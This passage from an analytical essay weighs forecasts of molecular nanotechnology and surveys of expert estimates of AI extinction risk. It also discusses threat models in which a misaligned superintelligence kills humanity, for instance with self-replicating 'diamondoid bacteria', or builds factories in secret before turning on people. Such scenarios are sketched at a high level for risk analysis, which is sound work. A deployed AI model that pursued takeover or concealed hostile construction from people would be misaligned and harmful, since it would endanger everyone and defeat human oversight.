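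The Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Merkle led from the early 2000s, shows how unreliable forecasts in this field have been. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist under the pen name titotal, describes the group's plan to place carbon on diamond, then build complex structures, then do this on a huge scale in parallel, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. The group hoped to complete the first three stages by 2023 and to have factories on sale by 2030.

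Only one experimental team joined, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. It worked on diamond for ten months and got just a few blurred images, partly because a damaged probe was hard to repair. The team then switched to silicon, which is much easier to prepare. titotal concluded that at the current rate of research such factories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all.

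CBN's first results, which came little more than two years later, suggest that titotal was too pessimistic about the first stage, at least on silicon. They also show that the early theoretical work was more useful than it had seemed, since CBN's tool closely resembles the germanium-tipped designs that Freitas and Merkle had studied by computer. But enthusiasts have been wrong by much more. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and in 2004 Freitas and Merkle suggested 2015 to 2019 for the first assembler. CBN has reached the first stage for a few reactions and has begun the second, but we can infer little from this progress about how long the last two stages would take.

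### Could a superintelligence design the machines?

Many people who fear AI think a superintelligence would develop molecular manufacturing much faster than humans would. They argue that, if physics allows such machines, people mainly lack the knowledge to build them, and a superintelligence would be extremely good at acquiring knowledge. It might not need CBN's microscopes. In one version of the argument, it would design proteins for existing laboratories to make, then use them as crude tools to build stronger and more precise ones. Yudkowsky has described a possible result: machines he called "diamondoid bacteria", which would multiply using sunlight and air, spread unnoticed through the atmosphere and kill everyone at once.

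titotal doubts that intelligence could replace slow experiments. Nobody can solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly for more than a few particles, so chemists use approximations, and a good simulation can take a supercomputer days or weeks. Laboratory work is slow for more ordinary reasons. People have to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last experiment failed. Even a very fast AI would have to wait for all this unless somebody first built an enormous automated laboratory. A theorist could also easily have missed the difficulty with probes that defeated Moriarty's team on diamond.

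Several readers replied that a superintelligence might solve problems that people cannot. One wanted titotal to show that the machines are physically impossible, for example because a replicator could not store enough energy to make its own bonds. Another pointed to protein folding, which is intractable in theory for the hardest cases, although AI now predicts the shapes of most natural proteins well. Useful approximations might exist for molecular machines too.

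That is a good reason not to treat the difficulty of exact calculation as decisive. But Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes by training on about 170,000 structures that experimenters had determined over decades. The carbon-placing experiments at prepared sites amount to 351 attempts. Without a comparable amount of data, an AI would have to rely much more on theory or do the experiments itself.

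CBN's own work offers some evidence for each side. In the experiments, the tool that places carbon nearly always transferred it to the chip. Calculations gave the carbon–germanium bond on the tool a strength of 5.200 electronvolts and the carbon–silicon bond on the chip 5.139, so one might have expected the carbon to stay on the tool about as often as not. The simple calculation was a poor guide here, and researchers had to try the reaction to learn the outcome.

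The redesigned tool is better evidence for the optimists. Blue and colleagues reasoned that replacing the germanium atom with carbon would strengthen the bond to the carbon pair, so that the tool would pull out silicon instead of leaving its carbon behind. They also shortened the legs. The new tool worked in all 163 trials. An AI that made many such good predictions could save years of work, even if it still had to test each one.

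titotal's analysis covered roughly the next decade and assumed that no intelligence explosion would happen in that time. Its picture of AI as a tool that saves physicists some coding is already out of date. But faster coding does not make samples easier to prepare. AI could help more by running the microscopes, since CBN's procedure consists largely of repeated approaches and images, and Moriarty has suggested using machine learning to position atoms. AI will therefore probably bring molecular manufacturing sooner, perhaps by decades. The claim that a superintelligence could do it in days or weeks is much weaker, because it assumes that hardly any experiments are necessary, and nobody has given strong evidence for that.

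### Does the danger from AI depend on nanotechnology?

The argument that misaligned AI could kill everyone does not depend on molecular machines. A much more capable opponent would need only some way to defeat people, and several exist or could exist without new chemistry. One of titotal's critics noted that Yudkowsky often says nanotechnology is not essential to his case. titotal agreed that the investigation concerned one proposed method and did not refute the whole argument.

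Nanotechnology matters more to the idea that everyone could die without warning. An AI that killed everyone today would soon lose its electricity, and nobody would repair its chips. To survive, it would first need machines that could run power stations, mines and chip factories without human help. Replicators might let it build these machines quickly and in secret. Without replicators, it would need many robots and ordinary factories, which would probably take years to build and would be hard to hide.

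Those years would help only if people understood what was happening, and they might not if, as MIRI fears, they were building the factories themselves. So if nanotechnology can't be developed quickly, people would have longer to stop a hostile AI, but extinction would not necessarily be much less likely. titotal thinks people would have a very good chance of detecting an attempt to build nanomachines if they looked. That is plausible as long as the work needs specialised microscopes, but less so if it could be done with proteins made in ordinary laboratories.

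### Which technology should come first?

Yudkowsky, in a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, and Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, argued that it would be better to develop AI before nanotechnology. An aligned superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do little to make AI safe. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive it and then face AI as well.

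Suppose nanotechnology carries a 10 percent risk of extinction and superintelligence 30 percent. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.7, so the total risk is 37 percent. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk is 30 percent. Someone who wants nanotechnology first must therefore believe that the extra time would make AI safer, not just that AI is the more dangerous of the two. In this example, the delay would have to cut the risk from AI to below about 22 percent.

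Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology might instead make AI more dangerous. Molecular machines could build enormously powerful computers, which would make it easier to create AI by brute force but no easier to align it. If that raised the risk from AI to 40 percent, the total risk with nanotechnology first would be 46 percent. Bostrom acknowledged that the case for getting superintelligence early holds only if waiting would not make it safer, but people who want to slow AI down think it would.

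The argument also supports hurrying AI only if nanotechnology might otherwise arrive first. That seemed quite possible in 2002, when Bostrom ranked the misuse of nanotechnology above AI as a danger. It seems much less likely today, because AI does a large share of AI research and the most advanced carbon pattern contains only 18 atoms. If replicators are at least 30 years away, delaying superintelligence by five or ten years adds almost nothing to the danger from them. The exception would be an AI too weak to protect people from replicators but good enough at chemistry to help someone build them.

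## What probabilities have been put on extinction, and what they are worth

Estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it range from about zero to 99.9 percent. Estimates for nanotechnology are much rarer, and the main one dates from 2008.

### The surveys

In July 2008, people at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks guessed the chances of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports their median estimates for human extinction: 5 percent from superintelligent AI, 5 percent from molecular nanotechnology weapons, 0.5 percent from a nanotechnology accident and 19 percent from any cause.

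The participants seem to have expected the two technologies to kill in different ways. They gave nanotechnology weapons a 25 percent chance of killing at least a million people and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. For AI, the median estimate was 10 percent for a million deaths and 5 percent for both a billion deaths and extinction, which suggests they thought an AI that killed a billion people would probably kill everyone else too. The tenfold gap between nanotechnology weapons and accidents fits Freitas's view, and Drexler's later view, that misuse is the greater danger.

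Sandberg and Bostrom did not want anyone to take these figures too seriously. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. People who travel to a conference on catastrophes probably also worry about catastrophes more than most people do.

A few years later, Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked four groups to estimate how human-level AI would turn out for humanity, supposing it came to exist. Their paper, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (reposted 2025), gives an average probability of 18 percent for an existential catastrophe. The figure was 24 percent among people from a conference on artificial general intelligence and 8 percent among the most-cited AI researchers.

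The best-known survey is much larger. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report answers that 2,778 researchers with publications at six leading AI venues gave in October 2023. They worded the question about catastrophe in four ways, and each researcher saw two of them:

| What the researchers estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 5% | 9% |
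| Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or such disempowerment | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. None of the questions asked about extinction alone, although news reports often describe the results as if they did. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, admits in an *FAQ* defending it that literal extinction may account for only a small part of what respondents feared.

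Grace and colleagues also asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make the researchers most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose a slower pace, 38 percent a faster one and 27 percent the current one. So in 2023 most did not see speed as the problem, though many thought AI might be catastrophic. Some would probably answer differently after the events of 2026.

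In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, gives the median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 as 3 percent for the experts and 0.38 percent for the superforecasters. Debate hardly narrowed the gap. The institute lists AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics among the threats, but not nanotechnology, which by then was no longer grouped with AI as a major threat.

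### What individuals say

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of 10 to 20 percent from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks; 20 percent from Yoshua Bengio; 10 to 25 percent from Amodei; more than 80 percent from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; and 99.9 percent from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun considers the chance effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Many such estimates don't specify a time period, and some people mean extinction while others mean any permanent loss of control.

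In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, sees "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. He thinks people's actions over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. He uses the figure, which he does not claim is precise, to convey that the most basic disagreements about AI safety remain open, and he doesn't expect anyone to settle them in time.

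Uncertainty about extinction doesn't by itself imply a probability of 50 percent. If extinction requires five independent things to go wrong, and each has an even chance of doing so, the probability of extinction is about 3 percent. If survival instead requires all five to go right, the probability of extinction is about 97 percent. Sceptics tend to describe the problem in the first way and MIRI in the second, so two people who are equally unsure about every step can reach very different estimates.

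Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November he opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and running the world, with nobody able to stop them (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but a takeover need not kill everyone, so his estimate for extinction must be lower than his estimate for takeover.

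A week later, speaking as a private citizen in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the risk of AI takeover over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers race ahead without precautions. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he puts the risk over three years near 50 percent if AI companies fail to act.

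A steady risk of 10 percent a year adds up to only 27 percent over three years. A 50 percent risk over the same period would require a yearly risk of nearly 21 percent. The two estimates are still compatible, because one allows for the possibility that companies take precautions and the other assumes that they don't. The danger might also grow from year to year.

Conditions and dates like these easily get lost. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote that the chance of AI killing all humans was ">10% within the next decade". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes this correctly but a few lines later describes it as a chance of extinction by 2030.

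### Why the numbers differ so much

The wording of a question strongly affects even experts' estimates. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate was 10 percent for a catastrophe due to loss of control, but only 5 percent for a catastrophe due to AI advances of any kind. Loss of control is just one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Different researchers answered the two questions, and naming a specific cause probably made disaster easier to imagine.

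A related study found a much larger effect. According to Grace and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when they saw the odds of some rare events before answering, such as a one in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning. A reduction that large would turn an answer of 5 percent into roughly one in 20 million.

AI Impacts doubts that the researchers who said 5 percent meant something as small as 0.0001 percent. Someone who wanted to enter 0.0001 percent as a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or somewhat higher figures, even though they'd had plenty of time to compare AI with other rare dangers. This is a good defence of the AI researchers' answers, but it is weaker for surveys of the public, where how the question is asked may determine most of the answer.

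Estimates also depend on who is asked. The audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent on a question adapted from the 2023 survey, compared with 16.2 percent among the researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to the kind of people who attend such events. But the organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, and AI had advanced a great deal since the survey.

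Critics suspect a similar bias among the researchers. Only 15 percent of those whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the survey alongside effective altruism, a movement that increasingly focuses on threats like AI. AI Impacts replies that its invitation did not mention risk, and that about 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. The strongest evidence against this bias is that the median was also 5 percent among researchers who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of such machines, and who had no obvious reason to join a survey to raise the alarm. But this also means that part of the result comes from people who had hardly considered the question.

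Answers also depend on whether the question assumes that advanced AI will exist. Someone who sees a 50 percent chance of superintelligence by 2100, and a 10 percent chance of extinction if it arrives, should answer 10 percent if the question assumes superintelligence and 5 percent if it does not. A reader who sees only the two figures might think they came from people who disagree.

Shendruk calls these estimates hunches with a percent sign because there are no past cases to learn from, and thinks that averaging them only turns many baseless numbers into one. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Shendruk quotes, likewise say that forecasters have no special knowledge, evidence or models that make their hunches more credible than anyone else's.

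The objection is right about precision, and it applies to LeCun's zero as much as to Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent. But people who refuse to give a number still have to decide whether to hurry, slow down or do nothing, and AI Impacts points out that each of these policies depends on a guess about the danger. Stating the guess at least lets others see what a person is assuming and check whether it fits that person's other beliefs.

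### Does accuracy on nearer questions help?

If nobody can check forecasts of extinction, one might trust the people who do best on questions with known answers. The tournament offers a chance to try this, because 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four advances in AI that then happened:

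| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. All four results mostly reflect one fact, that language models improved faster than people expected, so together they are not much stronger evidence than a single result, which favours the experts by only about 3 to 1. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns gives about 65 to 1, but that assumes the four results are independent.

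This is a good reason to trust the superforecasters of 2022 less about the speed of AI, but a much weaker reason to distrust them about whether fast AI would be deadly. Suppose a superforecaster gave a 20 percent chance to superintelligence by 2100 and a 2 percent chance to extinction if it came, for a total of 0.4 percent. If these results led the same person to raise the first figure to 90 percent, the total would be 1.8 percent, more than four times as high but still below the experts' 3 percent.

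Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends. Participants who did well were about as worried about existential risk as those who did badly. The tournament therefore doesn't show whose view of extinction deserves more trust.

AI experts did not reliably predict AI's progress either. In 2023 the researchers expected AI to take about 27 years to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, but it began doing so within three.

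The superforecasters have since revised their forecasts of how fast AI will progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), they expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts do. If their estimates of extinction risk stay low anyway, they must disagree with the experts about what powerful AI would do rather than when it will arrive.

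More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the institute's current panel has also forecast smaller disasters, including AI harm events and losses from cybercrime. These forecasts can build up a track record because people will survive to score them. They would be more informative about misuse than about takeover, since a machine that could defeat humanity might cause few small disasters first.

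### What a probability can do in the argument

The surveys show that some experts, not just outsiders, worry about extinction. They are weaker evidence that the danger is real, because the experts mostly based their estimates on the same arguments everyone else has considered. Someone who has already weighed the case that misaligned AI threatens human survival, and then adds the experts' 5 percent as further evidence, is partly counting the same arguments twice.

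A rough number can also show how much is at stake. The mathematician Timothy Gowers is too uncertain to take a position on how likely extinction is, but in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) he argues that if mathematicians could lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average. The figure is the same whether the risk falls from 50 percent to 49.9 or from 1 percent to 0.9. It depends on the size of the reduction, which nobody has measured either. Mathematicians' work might also raise the risk by just as much if it accidentally helped developers build dangerous AI sooner.

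The level of risk matters more to people who think delay costs lives. Even the superforecasters' 0.38 percent amounts to about 31 million deaths on average, but roughly that many people die every six months from all causes. If superintelligence would prevent those deaths, removing the whole of that risk would justify a delay of about half a year. Removing a risk of 5 percent would justify nearly seven years. (Both figures count only people now alive.)

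To judge whether rapid development threatens survival, we need to know how much the risk changes with speed. Someone who puts the risk at 90 percent may think a few extra years would hardly reduce it, while someone who puts it at 2 percent may think they would halve it. Christiano's estimates come closest to addressing this, since he says the risk is higher if developers race ahead without precautions. A survey in which the same people estimated the risk at two speeds of development would be much more useful here than another estimate of the total.
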